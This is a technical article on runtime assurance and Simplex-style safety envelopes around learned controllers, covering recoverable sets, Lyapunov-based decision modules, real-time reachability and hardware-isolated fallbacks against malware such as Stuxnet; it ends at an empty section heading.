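# Runtime assurance and Simplex-style safety envelopes around learned controllers

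## The control loop, the safe set and the fallback controller

Runtime assurance is a method for operating a controller that nobody has proved safe. Engineers add a simpler system that they can check, which monitors the controller's commands as it runs and replaces or alters those that would lead to harm. The idea took shape in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, which puts a verified fallback beside an untested controller. It has drawn new interest because many controllers are now neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote and can read. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real-world autonomous systems. They advocate the method, but they list applications as varied as road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft,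 spacecraft and manipulator arms.

### Feedback loops and setpoints

All of these systems are feedback loops. A sensor measures the plant, meaning the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a chemical column or a cooling system. A controller computes a command from the measurement. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or brake, carries out the command, and the plant's response changes what the sensor measures next.

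*Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for testing learned controllers on buildings, includes a simple loop of this kind. The plant is one zone of a building, and the actuator is a damper that lets in cool air. The controller calculates the error by subtracting the target temperature from the measured one. It then adds two terms to set the damper opening, one proportional to the present error and one proportional to the error accumulated over time. The second term corrects small, persistent errors. The controller then clips the result to the damper's minimum and maximum opening. The loop involves no learning, and engineers have long experience with controllers like it.

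The target temperature is a setpoint, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) define in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* as the target value for a closed-loop controller to achieve. Their example is a chiller, the machine that cools a building's water, which has a setpoint for the water's temperature. A supervisory controller selects the setpoints. In most chiller plants, this controller is a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which also controls when each machine turns on and off.

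Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane used a neural network as the supervisory controller. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements and returned a 12-component command of setpoints and on-off decisions. The existing local controllers handled the remaining control. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that control went back to the Sequence of Operations when no action available to the learned system was safe.

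Where the learned controller sits in the control stack therefore matters a good deal, and *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) says the literature tends to skip the question. (PID, the standard local controller, uses the damper's formula plus a third term for the error's rate of change.) Researchers habitually present reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions from the rewards that follow them, as the successor to PID, when they should argue for its place in the stack. A learned supervisor's mistakes have a more limited effect than those of a learned controller wired straight to the valves, because they pass through local controllers with their own limits. But those local controllers will also reach a bad target. If the supervisor sets the water temperature too high, the building overheats even though every local loop works correctly.

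### Why a neural controller resists verification

Verifying a controller means proving, before anyone uses it, that the plant will stay within its limits from every starting state in some range. The usual technique works on whole regions of states at once. A verification tool begins with a box that contains all the starting states and computes bounds on every command the network could issue for a state in that box. It then uses those bounds and the plant's equations to compute a region that contains every state the plant could reach after one control step, plus some it could not. The tool repeats this for each step. If the region never includes a forbidden state, the proof is complete. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may be unable to reach the forbidden states in the region. The overestimate tends to grow because each step starts from the region computed in the previous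 one.

Bounding the network's output is itself hard. In many networks, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, but over a box of inputs some neurons could be either. A tool can tighten its bounds by treating the two cases separately, but each split can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

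The yearly competition for tools that verify neural controllers inside their control loops shows roughly what is feasible. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 benchmark problems, in which the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. One benchmark is a cruise controller, with five layers of 20 neurons, for a car following another that suddenly brakes. All four tools proved it safe, and none took much more than three seconds. The proof covers the next five seconds of driving, for an initial speed that varies by less than one per cent.

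Results varied much more on a small drone whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. One tool proved five seconds of flight correct in 33 seconds, another needed 58 minutes, and a third succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of starting states to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem whose controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, although simulations looked fine. Verification can also fail because the controller is unsafe. Three tools showed that the controller in an airplane benchmark breaks its limits.

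Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analyze the network and the plant together. They certified discrete-time versions of six of the eight competition problems whose safety requirement holds, but still call scalability "the central obstacle". Tools can handle larger networks if they leave out the plant, but even for this task, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that verification "remains an open problem". A proof about a network alone also does not establish what happens when its outputs keep changing its inputs.

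Faster verification tools would not solve two problems. First, learned controllers change. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling model every day on all the data up to that day, so a proof about one day's network would not have applied to the next day's. Second, a proof needs a precise definition of correct behavior. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that any attempt to verify large general-purpose models directly faces severe problems of both scale and specification. They recommend putting a monitor and a verified safe controller around the model instead.

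Such a wrapper is easier to verify because the proof doesn't depend on the size of the network. It must show that the plant stays within its limits whatever command the learned controller sends. The parts to verify are the fallback controller, which is the simpler, trusted controller that can take over, and the decision module, which determines whose command reaches the plant. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder as the learned controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the learned controller changes.

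The proof covers only the limits, so a wrapper that never let the learned controller act would satisfy it but be useless. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the controller it wraps. Much of the hard mathematics shifts to determining the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe.

### The allowed set and the recoverable set

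Hobbs and colleagues illustrate that question with a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in the allowed set, the set of states that violate no limit now. But it can no longer stop in time, because braking at one g, about the acceleration of free fall, would take some 334 feet.

The states that matter for safety form a smaller set, the recoverable set, from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call the two the constraint set and the safe set.) For the car, with hard braking as the fallback, the boundary follows from school physics. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops, so at distance d from the wall it is recoverable only if

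v ≤ √(2ad).

At two feet and one g, that comes to a little under 8 miles per hour. Any faster, and the collision is already inevitable.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as on the plant. If the fallback brakes at only half a g, the highest recoverable speed at two feet drops to about 5.5 miles per hour, even though the car can brake harder. Control theorists use the term viability kernel for the largest set that any controller could protect with the available actuators. A fallback that underuses the brakes protects a smaller set, which leaves the learned controller fewer states to operate in.

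What makes the recoverable set useful is a property called forward invariance. A set S is forward invariant under a given controller if a state that starts inside S stays inside:

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t.

The recoverable set has this property under the fallback controller almost by definition. If the fallback can keep the plant within its limits forever from the current state, it can do so from every later state on the same path, so those states are recoverable too. The allowed set usually lacks the property, as the car shows. The decision module therefore has to monitor the boundary of the recoverable set, because it would act too late if it waited for the plant to leave the allowed set.

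Engineers can locate that boundary in two ways. They can work out a formula in advance, as with the car, and then checking a state at run time takes almost no computing. For plants with many state variables, the formula is often too hard to derive, or it describes a set much smaller than the true one. Engineers can instead simulate the fallback from the present state while the system runs and check whether the system stays within the limits. The simulation has to stop somewhere, so it must end in a state already known to be safe, such as a car at rest. Simulation works for more complicated plants, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

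### A server hall as a worked example

A hall full of computers serves as the worked example from here on. Its temperature T, in degrees Celsius, changes at the rate

dT/dt = 0.5 − u °C per minute,

where u is the cooling, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). With the cooling off, the computers heat the hall by half a degree a minute. At u = 0.5 the temperature holds steady, and at full cooling it falls by half a degree a minute. The limit is 32 °C, so the allowed set is every temperature up to and including 32. The learned controller picks u to save energy, and the fallback controller simply sets u = 1.

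In this simple form, the recoverable set and the allowed set are the same. A hall at exactly 32 °C is still recoverable because full cooling lowers the temperature at once, whereas a car keeps moving forward after it starts to brake.

The two sets differ because the fallback takes time to act. Suppose chilled water arrives four minutes after the command, and the hall has no cooling in the meantime. The temperature then rises two degrees before the fallback has any effect, so with the cooling off, only temperatures up to 30 °C are recoverable. A hall at 31 °C, like the car at the wall, is still within its limit, but it will pass 32 °C in two minutes whatever anyone does. For a delay of d minutes, the highest recoverable temperature is 32 − 0.5d °C.

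The decision module needs a further margin if it checks the hall only at intervals, because the learned controller might turn the cooling off between two checks. Luo and colleagues ran their system at five-minute intervals. If the checks were that far apart, the hall could warm by 2.5 degrees between them, and the module would have to switch to the fallback at any reading above 27.5 °C.

These numbers hold only if the model is accurate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real plant departs from it significantly. If new computers raised the heating rate from 0.5 to 1.2 degrees a minute, the hall would warm by 0.2 degrees a minute even at full cooling, and no temperature would be recoverable. Designers usually guard against this by allowing for a range of conditions. If the heating rate might be anything up to 0.8, the boundary with a four-minute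 delay moves from 30 °C to 28.8 °C, which leaves the learned controller a smaller region in which it is free to act.

### Ways to intervene, and what they all assume

There are three main ways to keep a plant inside such a region. Simplex switches to the fallback controller, which puts the hall on full cooling. A safety filter corrects the command as little as possible, often using a control barrier function, which limits how fast the plant may approach the edge of the safe region. In the hall without delays, at exactly 32 °C, the filter would raise a command from 0.3 to 0.5 and leave a command of 0.7 unchanged. A shield, computed beforehand from a model with discrete states, blocks any unsafe action the learned controller chooses before it reaches the plant.

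Every version assumes that the plant's state is known accurately enough. If the thermometer reads one degree low, a hall at 32.5 °C appears to be at 31.5 °C, and a mechanism that relies on the reading will let it stay there. The designer can subtract a known maximum error from the limit, but the error of a broken sensor, or one under an attacker's control, has no known maximum. Hobbs and colleagues recommend "reasonableness checks" that incoming data fall within a plausible range, which would catch a reading of 400 °C but not a thermometer stuck at 25 °C.

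The other assumption is that the trusted part runs as written. Proofs about the code of the fallback controller and the decision module depend on a working computer executing that code on time and on the resulting command reaching the actuator. A learned controller on the same machine could crash it or use up its processing time, and an intruder could overwrite the decision module. Hobbs and colleagues describe a partial defence called a "heartbeat", a signal that each component sends regularly so that its absence shows the component has stopped. A component running altered code could still send the signal and escape detection by this method.

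## 1996 to 2014: a verified fallback beside an untested controller

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the plant. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the first half of the 1990s and presented it at an aerospace conference in 1996. They expected the untested controller to be an ordinary program that might contain bugs, not a neural network.

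### Upgrading a plant that could not stop

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a manufacturing process and demonstrated the gain on a pilot plant. The change required only new setpoints and small edits to the control programs, but the factory never adopted it. The technician who wrote those programs had left. The last attempt to modify them had shut down the whole process at a cost of thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to risk another shutdown.

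Critical systems usually ran copies of one program on several computers and followed the majority. This protects against a broken computer, but not against a design error, which every copy shares. It also produces what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

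They judged a controller by its effect on the plant. Two controllers can issue different commands and still meet the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. A new controller could so run the plant as long as the plant stayed within its limits, with a trusted controller ready to take over. During an upgrade, the system first fed live measurements to the new program and monitored its output without using it. Once the output settled, the system gave the new program control and turned the old one off.

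Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. The researchers reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

### Sha's case for a simple core

In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Sha (2001) turned this design into a general argument about reliability. Many engineers believed that a system becomes more robust if several teams write different versions of its software. Sha asked whether this is still true when the teams share one budget.

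A slide summary of the paper by Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, sets out its three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, extra effort brings diminishing returns, and budgets are finite. Sha's model gives the probability that a program of complexity C, built with effort E, runs for a time t without failing:

R = e^(−kCt/E), where k is a constant.

If k, C and t are all 1 and a single team spends an effort of 10, its program works with probability e^(−1/10), or about 90 per cent. If three teams split that effort equally, each program works with probability e^(−3/10), or 74 per cent. A majority vote, which needs at least two of the three to be right, then succeeds only 83 per cent of the time, so diversity has made the system less reliable. With ten times the effort, voting does better than the single program, succeeding 99.7 per cent of the time against 99.0 per cent. But the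 voting figures depend on the assumption that the three programs fail independently. This assumption favours voting, and Foo notes that nobody has a method to ensure it holds.

Now suppose that half of the original effort goes into a complex program and half into one that is a tenth as complex. A perfect test detects any failure of the complex program, so that the simple one can replace it. The complex program works 82 per cent of the time and the simple one 98 per cent, and both fail at once less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The simple program accounts for most of the improvement, but the result also depends heavily on the perfect test, which Sha acknowledged is hard to achieve in practice.

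*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting to show how a test can work. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, a slow and simple method, but not a much faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the items without changing, adding or deleting any, then quickly check that each item is in order relative to the next. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, they use bubble sort instead. The result is always correct and usually fast.

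A control command often has no such test, because nobody can say whether 40 per cent cooling is the "correct" command. Sha's answer is that the system can execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still recover from the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The 747 laws were trusted because of more than 25 years of service, which is a different kind of evidence from a formal proof.

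### Which parts need proof

The mature form of Simplex has three parts: a complex controller, a fallback controller and a decision module. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines them precisely. The complex controller pursues the system's goals and needs no proof. It may contain faulty logic or programming errors, and a learned controller can fill the role without changes to the rest of the design. The fallback controller needs a proof of its recoverable set, and the decision module needs a proof that it never lets the complex controller take the plant out of that set. Engineers must also verify that the code of the fallback controller and decision module matches the design.

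Even correct code is useless if it runs late. Abdi and colleagues describe an execution order that helps when the fallback, the complex controller and the decision module share a processor. In each control cycle, the fallback runs first and leaves its command in the actuator's buffer. The complex controller runs next. The decision module runs last and overwrites the fallback's command only if the complex controller's command is safe. If the complex controller hangs, the fallback's command is already in place. An operating system crash can still stop all three, so later designs moved the fallback to separate hardware.

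*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture's use from testing new controllers and updating running systems to computer security, and more recently to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

### An ellipsoid inside the limits

The decision module needs a description of the recoverable set that it can check in a fraction of a control cycle. *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) credits the original method to Seto and colleagues, and *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets out its steps.

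The designer first approximates the plant near its operating point by a linear equation,

ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where x lists the deviations of the state from its setpoint, ẋ is their rate of change and u is the command. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B describes how commands affect it. The safety limits become linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h, with one row for each limit. The fallback is a fixed matrix K that turns the measured deviations into a command, u = Kx, so under the fallback the plant obeys ẋ = (A + BK)x.

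The proof relies on a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction,

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a symmetric matrix chosen so that V is zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else. Control theorists call V a Lyapunov function if it always decreases as the plant moves. Under the fallback, its rate of change is

dV/dt = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x.

If the matrix in square brackets is negative definite, meaning that this expression is negative for every x except zero, V falls steadily towards zero. The plant then cannot leave the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, because V would have to rise. If the ellipsoid also fits inside the safety limits, it is a recoverable set, and checking whether a state belongs to it takes a few multiplications.

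The server hall has only one state variable, so its ellipsoid is just a range of temperatures. A trolley on a two-metre track shows the shape better. Let x be its distance in metres from the middle of the track and v its velocity, and let the fallback accelerate it by −x − 2v metres per second squared. One suitable function is

V = 1.5x² + xv + 0.5v²,

which falls at the rate x² + v². The ellipse V < 1 just fits between the ends of the track, and within it the fallback never needs an acceleration above 3 metres per second squared. Suppose the trolley is 0.8 metres from the middle. If it is moving back towards the middle at half a metre per second, V is 0.685 and the trolley is inside the ellipse. If it is moving outwards at the same speed, V is 1.485 and it is outside.

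For a larger plant, a computer has to find K and P. The difficulty is that the expression in brackets multiplies one unknown by the other. A change of variables removes the product. With Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, the condition that V decreases becomes

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means negative definite. The unknowns Q and Y now appear only linearly, which makes this a linear matrix inequality. The other requirements take the same form. For example, the ellipsoid respects a limit aᵀx ≤ 1 exactly when aᵀQa ≤ 1, and a similar inequality keeps the fallback's commands within what the actuators can deliver. Problems of this kind are convex, so a solver can find the largest ellipsoid that meets all the conditions without getting stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. It then recovers P as Q⁻¹ and K as YQ⁻¹. Abdi and colleagues report that designers used the method for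 systems as complicated as an automated landing of an F-16 fighter.

The proof applies to the linear equation, and Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that the original method assumed no outside disturbances. A gust of wind could push an aircraft across a boundary it would never cross in the model. Some plants also lack a precise model. Foo's summary mentions chemical processes, for which engineers may have to map the recoverable set by experiment.

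### Switching before the edge

Even with a perfect model, the decision module must switch before the plant reaches the edge of the ellipsoid, because it checks the state only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy. The designer multiplies the state's maximum rate of change by the time between checks and shrinks the recoverable set by that margin. The module then switches to the fallback whenever the state is outside the smaller set.

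In the server hall, the temperature rises by at most half a degree a minute. If the module checks every Δ minutes and the fallback takes d minutes to have any effect, the hall can warm for Δ + d minutes after a check that found nothing wrong. The highest reading at which the learned controller may keep control is therefore

32 − 0.5(Δ + d) °C.

With checks every five minutes and a four-minute delay, the hall can warm by 4.5 degrees, which gives the 27.5 °C threshold found earlier. Checking every minute reduces the possible warming to 2.5 degrees and raises the threshold to 29.5 °C. With the same cooling equipment, an operator could run the hall at 29 °C to save energy only with the faster checks.

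This calculation assumes the worst about the next command, but the decision module can read the command before passing it on. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use a rule of this kind for a delivery robot: the module predicts the state one control period ahead under the proposed command and switches if that state lies outside the recoverable set. Suppose that the hall's learned controller proposes a cooling level u and must hold it for five minutes. The module can accept it if

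T + 5(0.5 − u) + 2 ≤ 32,

where the 2 allows for the fallback's delay. If the learned controller proposes no cooling, the threshold is still 27.5 °C. If it proposes u = 0.5, which holds the temperature steady, it may keep control up to 30 °C. The module has to vet every command for this to work, and the plant has to respond to commands as the model predicts.

### Computing the reachable states at run time

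Checking more often reduces the margin but does not help if the ellipsoid itself is too small. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) calls this recovery region "usually very conservative". Bak, Johnson and colleagues give two reasons in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2014).

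One is the shape, because safety limits often form something like a box, and a ball inside a box leaves the corners empty. The ball fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions, 31 per cent in four, and a quarter of one per cent in ten.

The other reason is that the method excludes any state in which the fallback would push an actuator to its maximum. If the hall's fallback aimed for 27 °C by setting u = 0.5 + 0.2(T − 27), it would reach full cooling at 29.5 °C. The guaranteed region would end there, even though full cooling would also cool a hall at 31 °C. The region is symmetric about the setpoint, so its lower edge would be at 24.5 °C. The decision module would then take control from the learned controller when the hall got too cold, even though a cold hall breaks no limit.

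Designers could instead simulate the fallback from a grid of starting states and store the results, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bak and colleagues calculate that 100 values for each of 11 variables make 10²² points. At a microsecond each, the simulations would take 317 million years. To finish within an hour, the designer could use only about seven values per variable, which for an angle means one every 51 degrees. The simulations also wouldn't show what happens from states between the grid points.

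*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), presented in December 2014, kept the ellipsoid but allowed the plant to leave it. At each check, the decision module computes a region containing every state the plant could reach if the complex controller's command ran for one more control interval, then computes where the fallback could take the plant from there. It accepts the command if the region never touches a safety limit and, under the fallback, eventually lies wholly inside the ellipsoid. The computation can stop at that point because the earlier proof covers everything afterwards. If the check fails, the module switches to the fallback. This switch is never too late, because the previous check established that the fallback could recover from the current state.

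For example, a trolley moving outwards 0.8 metres from the middle is outside the ellipse, so the classical rule would already have switched to the fallback. But the fallback would stop the trolley about 0.89 metres from the middle, still on the track, and bring it back inside the ellipse about 0.6 seconds after taking over. A module that computed this could leave the complex controller in charge for longer.

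Existing tools for computing reachable states were too slow to run inside a control loop, so Bak and colleagues wrote their own algorithm, which encloses the possible states in a box. For each face of the box, it uses the designer's bounds on the plant's motion to calculate the fastest that any nearby state could move outwards. It then moves the face outwards at that speed for one time step and repeats the process for the next. As in verification before use, the box may be larger than necessary but is never too small. The algorithm first uses coarse time steps to get a quick answer, then keeps halving the step size and rerunning until its time runs out. A slower processor therefore produces a looser box and more needless switching to the fallback, but the plant is no less safe.

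Bak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with four state variables and a limited motor. The new rule enlarged the region in which the complex controller could operate by 227 per cent compared with the earlier rule. The best possible gain, estimated by simulation, was 247 per cent. But the test covered only one small plant, and the boxes become looser as the algorithm computes further ahead.

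### From the pendulum to cars and delivery robots

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) extended the algorithm to one-tenth-scale racing cars. The decision module computes every position the car could reach over a short horizon under the current controller's command. It also predicts the positions of opposing cars, assuming each keeps its speed and direction. If the car's reachable positions overlap an obstacle or an opponent's predicted positions, the module switches to a fallback designed to avoid collisions.

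Because the module does not use the controller's internals, Musau and colleagues could try it with several kinds, including machine-learned controllers and programs that track a path or steer for the widest gap. They varied the cars' speeds and the number of opponents, ran trials both in simulation and on the cars' own computers, and studied how uncertainty makes the switching more conservative. The assumption about opponents is a weak point, because another driver can swerve or brake. A car with no collision ahead within the horizon may also be in a state from which the fallback cannot save it, whereas under the test used by Bak and colleagues, a pendulum that has returned to its ellipsoid is provably recoverable.

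Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, that a small processor computing reachable states during operation may not finish within the control period, while fixed ellipsoids are quick to check but reduce performance. They do most of the computation at the design stage. For each of several operating conditions, they first prove that a small core of states is recoverable, then use reachability analysis to find a larger set of states from which the fallback returns the robot to that core. While the robot drives, the decision module selects and combines the stored sets that fit its current conditions. It can also choose among several fallbacks.

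They tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a real robot, whose learned controller had been trained to imitate recorded driving. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. A guarantee depends on the worst case, since a single late decision could let an unsafe command through.

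### The cost of caution

Sha expected the fallback to interfere very little. According to Foo's summary, the 2001 paper argued that a simple controller built for stability generally has a larger safe region than a complex one built for performance, so the complex controller would rarely take the system into a state from which the fallback could not recover it. This may well be true of all the states that are actually recoverable. But the decision module can rely only on the states that designers have proved recoverable, so it switches needlessly when the system leaves those states but could still be recovered.

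Rapid switching between controllers can destabilise a plant even if each controller is stable by itself, so the 2025 design by Jäger and colleagues keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time after each switch. A needless switch therefore deprives the robot of its learned controller's benefits for at least that long.

Designers can avoid some of this by requiring less of the fallback. In the original Simplex, both controllers performed the same task, but one did it better. The Safe-visor paper points out that later designs with larger recoverable sets often have a fallback that keeps the plant safe but can't finish the task. A delivery robot, for example, might stop safely on the pavement without delivering its parcel.

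Some plants cannot be made safe by stopping them. Sha and colleagues intended their safety controller specifically for plants that are not fail-safe, meaning that a failure can cause damage. A drug pump can withhold a dose that might be lethal, and a slow vehicle on an empty road can brake to a halt, but an inverted pendulum falls if its controller stops, and an aircraft has to keep flying. For such plants, the fallback must keep computing correct commands until it can return control or a human takes over.

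The server hall falls between these cases. Full cooling protects it only while the pumps and chillers run. If they stop, the hall goes from 27.5 °C to its limit in nine minutes. Operators could still shut down the computers to remove the source of heat, but that would also end the service the cooling was there to support. Slow plants like this one give people time to act. Abdi and colleagues make the same point about physical inertia, contrasting temperature control with unstable systems such as aircraft, where a fault in the control computer leaves far less time to recover.

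## 2009 to 2026: protecting the fallback when the computer is compromised

In early versions of Simplex, the fallback controller and the decision module ran on the same processor and operating system as the untested controller. This protected the plant only from errors in the controller program itself, which *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) calls application-level faults. It did not protect against system-level faults, which occur in underlying software such as the operating system or a device driver. If the server hall's operating system froze, the proven fallback could not run, and the cooling might stay off until the temperature passed its limit.

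Jagtap and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify a whole computing platform, including the operating system. Designers have instead tried to make the fallback independent of the software around it.

### A separate chip for the fallback

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the fallback and the decision module to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a separate chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The complex controller stayed on an ordinary processor. A fallback built from circuits needs no operating system, so a crash on the main processor cannot stop it.

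The design process also reduced the amount of handwritten code. Software constructed and checked a formal description of the architecture and generated the code that configures the chip. The design withstood faults that the researchers injected into the controller software and operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also designed a heart pacemaker this way and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation. Bak's master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), applied the method to an industrial case. Bak used model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to develop and verify the decision module before generating its circuits.

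A spare core on the main processor would be cheaper than a second chip, but it would provide weaker isolation. Jagtap and colleagues point out that the cores of most commercial processors share a lot of hardware. A fault in a core with the highest privileges can change the power and clock settings of the whole chip, so full isolation requires two separate boards.

### Stuxnet and the change of aim

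System-Level Simplex was meant to tolerate faults. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had infected industrial control systems built by Siemens. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how it reprogrammed the small industrial computers that set the speed of motors. In one sequence, it repeatedly drove a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2 hertz, then 1,604 hertz. The motor's normal range was 807 to 1,210 hertz. The worm also concealed the altered code, so the system appeared to engineers to be working correctly, perhaps for months.

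Unlike a bug, an intruder can look for the most damaging command and disable the fallback before sending it. Inspecting the code beforehand doesn't help if somebody replaces it afterwards, and Mohan and colleagues note that even a completely trusted controller can be compromised. Earlier designers had used Simplex mainly to avoid verifying complex software. Mohan and colleagues used it to keep the plant safe after malware had taken over the complex controller, and did not try to prevent the initial infection.

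### Timing the controller

The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) keeps the separate chip but has it monitor the computer as well as the plant. A traditional control program repeats the same short calculation many times a second, so its running time hardly varies. If an intruder adds code, the program takes longer to run.

In the prototype, a desktop processor running Linux balanced an inverted pendulum, computing a new command 50 times a second. An FPGA contained the fallback, the decision module and a timing monitor. The processor had no direct connection to the motor. It read sensor values from the FPGA and wrote its commands back there, and the decision module chose which command to pass on. The processor also sent the FPGA a message each time the control program started or finished. If a message came too early or too late, the decision module switched to the fallback. The monitor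 also checked for regular messages from the idle task, which runs when the processor has nothing else to do. Otherwise an intruder could have left the control program alone and run other code between its runs.

The control program's running time settled between 13,070 and 14,660 clock cycles, a spread of about 0.6 microseconds. To imitate an intruder, Mohan and colleagues inserted loops of arithmetic into the program, and even the shortest loop pushed the running time outside that range. They report that the system takes at most 5.7 microseconds to detect timing changes of 0.6 microseconds.

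The first figure is somewhat optimistic. The time messages took to reach the FPGA varied, so the monitor had to accept any running time from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. The program took between 4.8 and 5.4, so the fastest run could take 0.9 microseconds longer, or about 2,400 clock cycles, without causing an alarm.

For comparison, the researchers tested a decision module that monitored only the pendulum. They took over the controller and applied full voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest. The module detected the attack after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, which does not fit five cycles at 50 a second.)

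Simplex is supposed to keep the pendulum upright even with the slower detection, so the timing check mainly helps against kinds of damage that the designers left out of the safety limits. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2013), the conference version, says that its techniques could have done much to mitigate attacks such as Stuxnet. But the 2012 version says that Simplex protects only against states that designers already know to be unsafe. If the safety limits had not ruled out alternating between very high and very low speeds, which damages a motor, the decision module would have passed on Stuxnet's commands. The timing check might still have detected the extra code.

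A timing check can also miss an attack that changes only data, such as raising a setpoint, because the program takes as long to run as before. Predictable running times can also help an attacker. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (Chen, Hasan and Mohan, 2017) describes an attack in which a low-priority program records when the processor is busy and uses this to work out when each task runs. The attack succeeds up to 99 per cent of the time if the tasks have fixed running times. The paper also lists successors to S3A in which a trusted core monitors memory accesses or requests to the operating system, which gives an intruder more behaviour to imitate.

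### Timing a neural controller on shared hardware

A simple neural network performs the same number of multiplications and additions whatever its input, which might make its running time easier to check. The number also doesn't depend on the network's weights, the values it learned in training, so an intruder could replace them with a harmful set of the same size without changing the running time.

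The hardware is another obstacle. To get stable measurements, Mohan and colleagues turned off interrupts, moved other programs to different cores and shut down the neighbouring core, which shared a cache with the one they were timing. Even then, the operating system occasionally displaced the controller's data from the cache, adding 500 to 900 cycles, and traffic on a shared connection caused larger delays.

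Neural networks usually run in a much less controlled setting. Nesti and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the software and accelerator chips for neural networks are designed for good average speed, with little regard for the worst case. Graphics processors shorten the average response time but make delays highly variable, especially if several networks share one processor.

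In their own pendulum experiment, timing varied widely even without a graphics processor. The controller was a small network with 128 hidden neurons, running under Linux on ordinary cores. Passing it a measurement, running it and returning a command took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. That range is about 6,000 times as wide as the 0.6-microsecond band in S3A, so the extra time taken by an intruder's code could easily go unnoticed.

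A cloud server would probably be worse. Other customers' programs may compete for the same processor and memory, the plant's operator cannot shut down the cores they use, and the network adds delays, so a microsecond-scale check looks unworkable. The decision module can still enforce a deadline by switching to the fallback if no command arrives in time. In a server hall that needs a command every five minutes, this would detect a crashed server or a broken connection. It would not detect an intruder who sends harmful commands on time, so the decision module would still have to check the commands or the hall's temperature.

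### Rebooting before an intruder can do harm

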